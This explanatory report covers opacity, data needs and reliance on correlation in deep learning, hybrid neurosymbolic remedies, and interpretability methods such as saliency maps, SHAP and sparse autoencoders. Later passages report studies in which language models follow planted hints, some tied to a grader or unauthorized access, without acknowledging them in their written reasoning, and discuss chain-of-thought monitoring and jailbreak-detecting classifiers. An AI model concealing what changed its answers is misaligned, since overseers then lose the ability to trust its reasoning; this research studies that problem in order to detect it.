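# Three limits of deep learning and the hybrid remedies: opacity, data needs and reliance on correlation

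## What the critique says and what hybrid AI is

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting their weights to reduce error on data. It underlies chatbots, image generators, speech recognition and most of what people now mean by AI. Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks have limits that come from the method itself. Three of their complaints have lasted: people cannot easily tell what a trained network computes, training takes far more data than a person needs, and the network picks up correlations instead of causes. Many of these critics conclude that neural networks have to work with symbolic AI, an older approach that applies stated rules to explicit symbols. Hybrid AI, which researchers usually call neurosymbolic AI, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning or explicit knowledge.

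### Networks, rules and unfamiliar cases

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that identifies handwritten digits, for example, takes as input the brightness of each pixel, which is 784 numbers for a 28-by-28-pixel image. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, and the last layer has ten output units, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit whose unit has the largest output.

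The weights start out random, and so do the answers. During training a program feeds in an image with a known label, say a 2, and computes an error E that is large when the output for 2 is low. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out, for each weight w, how E would change if w rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

new w = old w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the step size. After many thousands of images, the outputs mostly match the labels, although nobody has written down what a 2 looks like.

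Symbolic AI starts from rules written by people rather than from examples. In *Deep Learning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) invents the word "schmister" for a sister older than 10 and younger than 21. A program can store this definition as a rule: IF a person is your sister AND her age is above 10 AND below 21, THEN she is your schmister. The program needs no training examples, works for every family, and gives answers that anyone can trace to the rule. But somebody has to write the rule and supply the ages and relationships as clean symbols, because the program cannot read them from a family photograph. The work gets much harder when the knowledge is large and messy. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write common sense down as logic, now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like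 Intelligence?* (2025), and its rules still run into exceptions, such as people who do not love their children.

The two kinds of AI also behave differently on unfamiliar cases. The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of cases in a model's training data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those cases and the ones it is used on. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks on a very simple rule, f(x) = x, which one line of ordinary code can apply correctly to odd and even numbers alike. The inputs were in binary, so the units for 4, 2 and 1 together stood for 7, and the training set held only even numbers. The networks copied those correctly, along with some new even numbers, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they produced 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the correct value for the last output unit was 0 in every training example, and nothing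 in training pushed the weights toward producing a 1 there. Adding units or layers did not help.

Those networks had at most three layers and are now outdated. The experiment is still useful because it isolates the mechanism, which is that training constrains a network's behavior only where there are data.

### From 1988 to Marcus's ten concerns

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic version of the critique in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because the two thoughts combine the same parts in different roles. A network that learns associations between patterns could acquire one ability without the other. They were arguing about theories of the human mind, and the networks they considered were tiny.

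Brenden Lake and three colleagues applied the argument to deep learning in 2016, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They compared how people and neural networks learn new written characters and new video games. They argued that people need few examples because they use models of cause and effect and reuse parts of what they already know.

Marcus then collected the complaints into ten concerns about the deep learning of the time:

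1. It needs very large amounts of data.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly, even to slightly altered tasks.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause within a sentence.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where the answer goes beyond what a text states.
5. It is not transparent enough.
6. Researchers have not integrated it well with prior knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
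7. It cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a largely stable world.
9. It approximates well, but users often cannot fully trust its answers.
10. It is difficult to engineer with.

This report covers opacity, data needs and reliance on correlation, which are the fifth, first and seventh limits on Marcus's list. Several of the others are practical consequences of these three. To illustrate the problem with causation, Marcus notes that a network can easily learn that height and vocabulary are correlated across a population, but can less easily represent the reason, which is that children grow while they learn words. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized this criticism the same year in *The Book of Why*, written with Dana Mackenzie. The book sorts causal questions into three levels and places ordinary prediction on the lowest.

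Parts of the list are out of date. Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, but any current chatbot can immediately apply his definition of a "schmister". He also considered unsupervised learning, in which a system might learn without human labels by predicting the next frame of a video, and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". Language models are trained in a closely related way, by predicting the next word, and they have greatly advanced open-ended inference. His forecast has held up better on interpretability.

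Marcus attributed many of the problems to one cause: networks do well close to their training data and start to fail further from it. The consequences he listed include the need for large amounts of data, poor transfer and the ease with which networks are fooled. He did not list opacity, and it doesn't seem to belong there, since a network could be perfectly robust and still be opaque, so a remedy for one limit may do nothing for another.

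Marcus was also less certain about opacity than later summaries of the critique suggest. He wrote that how much it "matters in the long run remains unclear". It might not matter if a system is robust and self-contained, but if the network is a component in something larger, engineers may need to see inside it to find faults. Doctors and traders might also want reasons for a decision. Marcus proposed keeping deep learning as one tool among many, valuable for perceptual classification, and integrating it with symbolic systems, which he thought excelled at inference and abstraction but had often proved brittle by themselves. He described the hybrids that existed in 2018 as "tentative steps".

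The argument has continued as the systems have changed. The AI100 expert panel's report *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) still listed data needs and trouble outside the training distribution among the weaknesses of deep learning. It gave the example of heart-lung transplants, which were too rare, at a few hundred worldwide, to train a network to predict their success. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the view that "scaling is all you need" and point to large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that it does and call the evidence "clear".

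### Ways of combining the two

Hybrids differ mainly in how they divide the work between neural networks and symbolic programs. In some, rules shape the training of a network. Logic tensor networks, for example, give each logical statement a truth value between 0 and 1, so that training can reward a network for coming closer to satisfying it. In others, a network guides a symbolic search. Go has about 10^170 possible board positions, far too many to search, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used a network to pick out the promising ones. In a third arrangement, a language model translates a question into Python code, which an ordinary interpreter then runs. A network can also handle only perception and pass the objects it recognizes to a symbolic program.

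Combining a neural network with a symbolic system does not guarantee that the two will work together. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate an English question about touching a blue object into Cyc's logical language. The output looked right at first, but according to Scientific American, one of its statements had the date touching the object.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places neurosymbolic systems along four dimensions, each of them a spectrum.

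*Reasoning* ranges from implicit inference, such as judging by similarity between learned patterns, to formal deduction. A language model that writes code and calls an interpreter falls between the two.

*Assurances* are guarantees that a system meets stated requirements. The weakest come from networks that developers train without any requirements and can only test from outside. Stronger assurances come from training that penalizes rule violations, or from a final layer that assigns zero probability to forbidden outputs. The strongest come from an architecture that makes violations impossible.

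*Interfacing* covers how well people can inspect what the system does and how well they can put their own knowledge into it.

*Learning* ranges from none, where people write the knowledge by hand, through learning from data alone, to learning guided by knowledge. In the most ambitious systems, the symbolic part changes too.

The table follows Chiatti and colleagues' assessments of three kinds of system. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs, and Lean is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof.

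| System | Reasoning | Assurances | Interfacing | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Explicit proof steps, but an opaque choice of which step to try | Lean guarantees that a finished proof is correct | People can add lemmas; the system cannot explain why it proposes one | The network learns within Lean's rules, and new lemmas extend the symbolic part |
| Language model with tools | Statistical prediction plus programs that run outside the model | Tests and compilers filter out bad results; the choice of tool remains fragile | People can read the programs and tool calls | Pretraining, then prompting or feedback from running code |
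| Causal model | Calculates the effects of interventions | Strong if the model is correct | People can read and edit the graph of causes | From data, within limits on what the data can reveal |

The AlphaProof row is the most relevant to opacity. A mathematician can check the finished proof completely and still not know why the network selected that approach. AlphaGo likewise provides no explanation of why a move is promising. The hybrid design makes AlphaProof's output verifiable but leaves its network as opaque as before, so calling the whole system "interpretable" is an overstatement.

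Chiatti and colleagues admit that their treatment of the dimensions is only qualitative. They offer no metrics, so placing a system on a spectrum is a matter of judgment. Their definition of neurosymbolic AI is also very broad. It includes chatbots that call a calculator and networks with physical laws in their training objective, as well as many leading systems whose builders did not intend them to be neurosymbolic. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, surveying work from 2020 to 2025, count a system as neurosymbolic only when symbolic structures with well-defined semantics take a direct part in learning or inference, which excludes tool use without such coupling. Much of the disagreement over whether hybrids are winning comes from writers using different definitions. This report uses "hybrid AI" in the broad sense, so it is especially important to ask what the symbolic part contributed in each case.

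Enthusiasts for hybrid AI also consider the engineering unfinished. *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen's report of the seminar that produced the four dimensions, calls seamless integration at scale for practical applications an open challenge.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Advocates of hybrids often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a large society of AI researchers. It drew 475 responses, about 20% of them from students and 67% from people whose main affiliation was academic. News reports combined the answers to three different questions into one verdict.

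One survey question was whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought not. Another was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. For that question, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", a figure that The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports. "Current AI approaches" covers every approach in use at the time, including hybrids.

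The third asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. At least half was the answer of 61.8%, including 24.8% who said three quarters or more, while 38.2% said a quarter or less. Only slightly over 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% represents about 160 people. Yet when the same group was asked which properties a process must have to count as reasoning, only 23.7% picked the use of a formal system and solver, and 37.4% picked guaranteed correctness. Many of those who thought a large symbolic share was necessary evidently had something looser than formal logic in mind.

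The survey is a fair record of opinion among people who chose to answer in 2024 or early 2025, before the models of 2026. It has no evidence on whether adding symbols reduces opacity, data needs or reliance on correlation, because none of the three questions covered them. Opinion also varied among prominent researchers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who argues that hand-built knowledge does worse than learning and search at scale, told the journal Nature that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

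### What would count as a fair test

To show that a hybrid remedy works, an experiment must compare it with a purely neural system that is strong for its time, give both the same task, and measure the limit itself. For data needs, that means measuring how many examples a system requires to reach a given accuracy. For reliance on correlation, it means measuring accuracy on cases where an association from the training data no longer holds. Opacity is harder to measure, but a test can check whether people who see an explanation then predict the system's behavior correctly or find a fault in it. High scores on the task alone are not enough, so AlphaGo's victory over a Go grandmaster is not evidence about any of the three limits.

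One comparison that comes close uses questions about scenes of simple objects, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. The robotics researcher Jiayuan Mao told Nature that a neural network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao's hybrid, in which a network recognizes the objects and a symbolic algorithm reasons about them, needs a tenth as many, and it still reaches 92% with 7,000 examples, or 1%. The comparison gives both systems the same task and uses the right measure, but a network that learns only from these examples is no longer the strongest neural alternative, because developers can now start from models with vast prior training on images and text.

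An older test of reliance on correlation used the Atari game Breakout. Researchers at the company Vicarious made small changes to the game, such as raising the paddle or inserting a wall in the middle of the screen, and A3C, a DeepMind system that had learned the original game, failed. Vicarious's alternative, schema networks, which use a causal model of the game's physics, handled a number of the variations. The test measured the relevant ability and compared schema networks with a strong competitor, but it covered only one game. Marcus, who cites the result in support of the critique, adds that schema networks apparently lacked the generality of DeepMind's method, which could learn many different games.

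## Why trained networks are hard to interpret

Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat every calculation it performs. For example, a network that reads 28-by-28-pixel digits and has one middle layer of 100 units contains 79,400 weights. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 22 hours to classify a single image. They would get the right answer, say a 2, but still not know why the network produced it. The network is hard to interpret because we lack a description of all that arithmetic in terms that people can understand and use.

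### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Arguments about opacity often go wrong because "interpretable" has several meanings. Lipton (2016) distinguished them in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and three of the resulting questions matter most here.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through to the prediction in a reasonable time. A three-line rule meets this standard, but the digit network doesn't, as much because of its size as because of the type of model it is. A deep decision tree or a formula with thousands of terms can be harder to follow than a small neural network. For this reason, the benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees.

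One test of interpretability is whether each part of a model makes sense on its own. In a decision tree, one branch might test whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, which any doctor understands. But even readable parts can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

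Explanations of a trained network's individual decisions are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method, or the model itself, produces them after training. A post-hoc explanation can be useful without describing the network's mechanism, just as people can explain their own decisions without knowing how their brains work. But someone still has to check that the explanation is true.

### Why weights and neurons carry no labels

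Only a network's inputs and outputs have assigned meanings. The programmer decides that one output unit stands for 2, but nobody assigns a role to the units in the middle. Gradient descent produces whatever weights reduce the error. If you swap two middle units along with their weights, the network still computes the same function.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that where a layer passes its numbers on without a nonlinear step, one can multiply them by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the following weights. The model behaves identically although every number inside that layer is different, so it makes no sense to ask what one of those numbers means by itself.

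A function that turns negative sums into zero acts on each unit, or neuron, separately. This can make training more likely to align a neuron with a single *feature*, a property of the input such as a color or a topic. Researchers have found neurons in image networks that respond cleanly to curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one neuron may respond to city names, date formats and pieces of programming code. Labeling it "cities" after looking at a few examples would miss much of what it does.

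A leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. Suppose a network must store three features, A, B and C, in two neurons. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair gives the values of the two neurons when only that feature is present. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the neurons' current values by the feature's pair and adds the two products. With only A present, the neurons' values are (1, 0), and the readouts for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative readouts to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. With A and B both present, the neurons' values are (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are recovered, but at half strength. With all three present, the neurons' values cancel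 to (0, 0), so every readout is 0.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, features clash in only about 1% of the inputs that contain any. If each is present in half of inputs, the figure is 57%. The example also shows why individual neurons are hard to interpret. The first neuron's value rises when A is present and falls when B or C is, so the neuron has no single meaning, although the direction for A does.

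Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed that training can find such arrangements without help. Their small networks had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer neurons and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In one experiment, five features of differing importance had to share two neurons. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the harm from overlap always outweighed the benefit, and networks never stored more features than they had neurons. The number of almost perpendicular directions rises exponentially with the number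 of neurons, so larger networks have much more room for overlap.

These were tiny networks trained on invented data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition as a hypothesis. Many directions in real models have a more specific meaning than single neurons do, and some of them influence behavior, which supports the hypothesis, but other findings count against it. Muddled neurons can also have other causes. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce them even when there are more neurons than features, so a bigger network would not necessarily be easier to interpret.

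### How post-hoc methods produce an explanation

Because the weights are so hard to interpret, most explanations used in practice come from methods that are applied after training and try to identify what the network's output responded to.

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for "bird" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Guided Backpropagation also works backward from the score but discards negative values along the way, while GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer and marks broader regions.

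*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining the decisions of any classifier. To explain a decision about a text, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The explanation is the short list of words with the largest weights.

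LIME exposed a fault in a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier, which was not a neural network, relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy score did not reveal this fault. But LIME has limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as retro, deleting patches of the picture will not reveal the rule. LIME also approximates the model near an input with a weighted sum, which fails if the model's output is highly nonlinear even there. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling is a source of uncertainty.

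SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It credits each feature with its average contribution across all the combinations of other features it could join. Suppose a lender's model gives an approval chance of 20% with no facts about an applicant, 50% with income alone, 30% with the credit score alone and 80% with both. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it 40. The credit score adds 10 or 30, so it gets 20. The two values add up to the 60-point rise from 20% to 80%.

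When there are many features, SHAP can't try every combination, so it approximates, partly by assuming that features are independent (*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, 2022). Real features seldom are, and Sawant and Krejčí (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that correlated inputs can distort both LIME and SHAP. They also note that equally accurate models trained on the same data can get very different feature rankings. This is not necessarily a fault in the methods, since the models may rely on different features.

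### What happened when researchers tested the explanations

An explanation of a network ought to change when the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and recomputing the saliency maps. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even after the networks had lost everything they had learned.

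Integrated Gradients is a method that adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized much of the network, the method's map still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the answer was unrelated to the original. A person checking by eye would have missed the difference. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten 0. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. The maps are so convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to call something a bird.

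*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its image model pass. Passing shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it describes the decision correctly.

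*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how a reasonably flexible model responds to small changes in a feature. The proof applies to every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to features add up to the gap between the model's output and its average or baseline output. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each contribution depends only on that feature's own function.

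Suppose, for example, that a model uses only income and gives one applicant a 60% chance of approval, while the average across applicants is 40%. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its contribution to be the full difference, +20 points. The contribution would be +20 whether a slightly higher income raised this applicant's chance or lowered it, because the average depends mostly on applicants with quite different incomes. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore can't learn it from the contribution.

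The theorem concerns the worst case, and real trained networks could behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the explanations showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a cruder method, changing the input and rerunning the model many times. For ten features, and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

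Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied the same standard to language models. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread code, reporting that a function called with 10 and 2 returned values from 2 to 9 when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which edits would change the behavior. Opus worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into separate features.

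None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model. They often found the relevant cue and the behavior, but rarely the causal link between them. One tool produces English descriptions of internal activity, and these included the link in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit mattered. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden quirk, so success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones.

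### What written reasoning leaves out

Current language models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text, but it does not necessarily match the computation that produced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' written reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. Each of 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first normally and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, so roughly three in ten explanations left out something that had changed the answer.

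| Content of the hint | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

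Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. The exact figures depend on the grading procedure, and a second one put the overall rate at 82.6%. People who read only the final answers would learn much less, since a rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

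Newer models also follow hints without mentioning them, but they do so less when using the hint requires calculation. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each could already answer. The hints pointed to a wrong answer, either by stating it (simple hints) or by giving a rule from which the model had to calculate it (complex hints). With simple hints, the rate at which models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint exceeded chance by 3 percentage points for some models and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always said so.

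This is probably because a model that needs written steps to work something out has to leave those steps in the text. That is encouraging for monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning, since many dangerous tasks are also difficult. But the experiment cannot rule out that models are less likely to follow a hint once they have spelled it out. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out the calculation even when they did not need to. They warn that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads the reasoning.

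Planted hints are convenient because researchers know the cause in advance, but Karvonen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes mathematical solutions in which a written step contains an error but the final answer is correct. The model must have corrected the error outside the text, so a reader who followed the steps literally would get a different answer.

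### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is a mistake to rely on explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when.

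A simple model can predict another model's outputs well and still misrepresent how that model produces them. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that race helped predict the scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model misdescribes how COMPAS calculates its scores.

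Rudin would instead use a model that people can read in full. The learning algorithm CORELS produced a list of three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

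Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that a readable model can match a neural network. Rudin has better evidence for tables whose columns are already meaningful. In a 2018 competition on predicting credit defaults, the organizers asked for a black box plus an explanation, but readable models performed just as well. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The readable algorithms helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly. Rudin suggests that a limited dataset often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple.

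Images are harder because a rule about single pixels would be meaningless to people. Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and add up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. They are less readable than a rule list. A person can see that the throat matched, but it remains unclear what in the throat the network responded to, because ordinary network layers still compute the match.

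Most of these results come from Rudin's own work, and none covers open-ended language. Rudin has proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. This is a strong rule for credit and bail decisions, but it does not help with language models, because nobody has built a readable model that comes close to a chatbot.

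## Methods for reading a trained network

No readable model can replace a chatbot, so many researchers try to work out what existing networks compute. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it runs. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained to separate features that overlap because of superposition.

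### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites the activations of one layer as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Each position in the list is a candidate feature. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use in *Steering LLMs?*, the steps are:

1. Record the activations x at one layer while the language model reads a word.
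2. Multiply x by the encoder's weights, add an offset for each feature, and set every result below that feature's threshold to zero. This gives the sparse code z.
3. Multiply each feature's value in z by the direction that the decoder has learned for it, then add up the results and a fixed offset. This gives the reconstruction x̂.

Training adjusts all of these learned numbers to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero values in z)

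Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. Without that penalty, the SAE could rebuild x from any mixture of features, and training would not push each feature toward a single meaning.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows how the loss works. Suppose an SAE has learned the directions A (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87) and C (−0.5, −0.87), and λ is 0.1. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The encoder gives A a value of 1 and the others 0, the reconstruction is exact, and the loss is 0.1. Setting A to 0 as well would remove the 0.1 penalty but add a reconstruction error of 1. When A and B are both present, a simple encoder again gives each a value of 0.5 instead of 1, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.435), half of the original (0.5, 0.87).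 Real SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of the activations.

An SAE learns its features without labels. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and proposes a label, such as "baseball". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat such a label as a hypothesis. A few chosen examples are weak evidence for it. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts how the feature behaves on new texts, including near misses such as a report on a cricket match. They also report that SAEs trained on language models with random weights sometimes scored about as well on interpretability as SAEs trained on real models. Some saliency maps failed a similar test, changing little when researchers randomized the network.

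Even a well-labeled feature can mislead. In a problem called absorption, a feature for animals might stay at zero on the word "dog" because a more specific dog feature already carries the information. Someone looking only at the animal feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected an animal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that a sparse autoencoder provides only one of several possible ways to split up the same activations, and that individual features can change when researchers retrain it.

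### Circuits and interventions

A list of active features shows what information is available at one layer, but the model may not use that information. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find out which features affect which others, and so how the model gets from input to output.

A program can estimate how much each active feature contributes to features in later layers, keep the largest contributions, and draw them as a graph from the input words to the predicted next word. For example, if a "baseball" feature in an early layer has a value of 4, and each unit adds about 0.5 to a "sports equipment" feature in a later layer, its contribution is about 2. If the later feature has a value of 2.5, "baseball" accounts for most of it. These estimates are approximate because the layers in between contain nonlinear steps. Some researchers use transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).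 A transcoder is trained to reproduce what one part of the network does to its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs activations. Other researchers include each SAE's reconstruction error in the graph to show what the features miss.

Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that the links in such a graph are only candidates. To test one, a researcher changes the earlier feature and checks whether the later feature and the output change as the graph predicts. The edit has to leave the rest of the activations unchanged. In the example with A and B both present, removing A means subtracting its decoded contribution, 0.5 × (1, 0), from the activations (0.5, 0.87), which leaves (0, 0.87). If the researcher instead passed on the SAE's edited reconstruction, (−0.25, 0.435), any change in the output would come partly from removing A and partly from losing what the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

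Researchers can also strengthen a feature. In a well-known example from 2024, strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature made a language model keep bringing up the bridge. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) describe this example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

A successful intervention shows that a feature can affect the output, but the model may not normally use it that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which researchers edited a direction made up of two components. One tracked the relevant concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit transferred a signal between them, so the answer changed through a route the model had not been using. Removing a component can lead to the opposite error. When researchers remove attention heads, the parts of a language model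 that move information between words, later parts can partly compensate, so a head that the model does use may look unimportant. Hu and colleagues compare this to experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region, so either experiment alone would give a misleading idea of what the region does.

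### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

An SAE can be worth using if it helps people do a task better than they could without it, even if it doesn't find the model's true features. Researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods on several tasks.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of classifiers for detecting harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations with weights learned from labeled examples. The SAE classifiers used only one or a few features. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to pick up fewer accidental patterns, so they also tested it on new datasets and on two jailbreaks absent from training.

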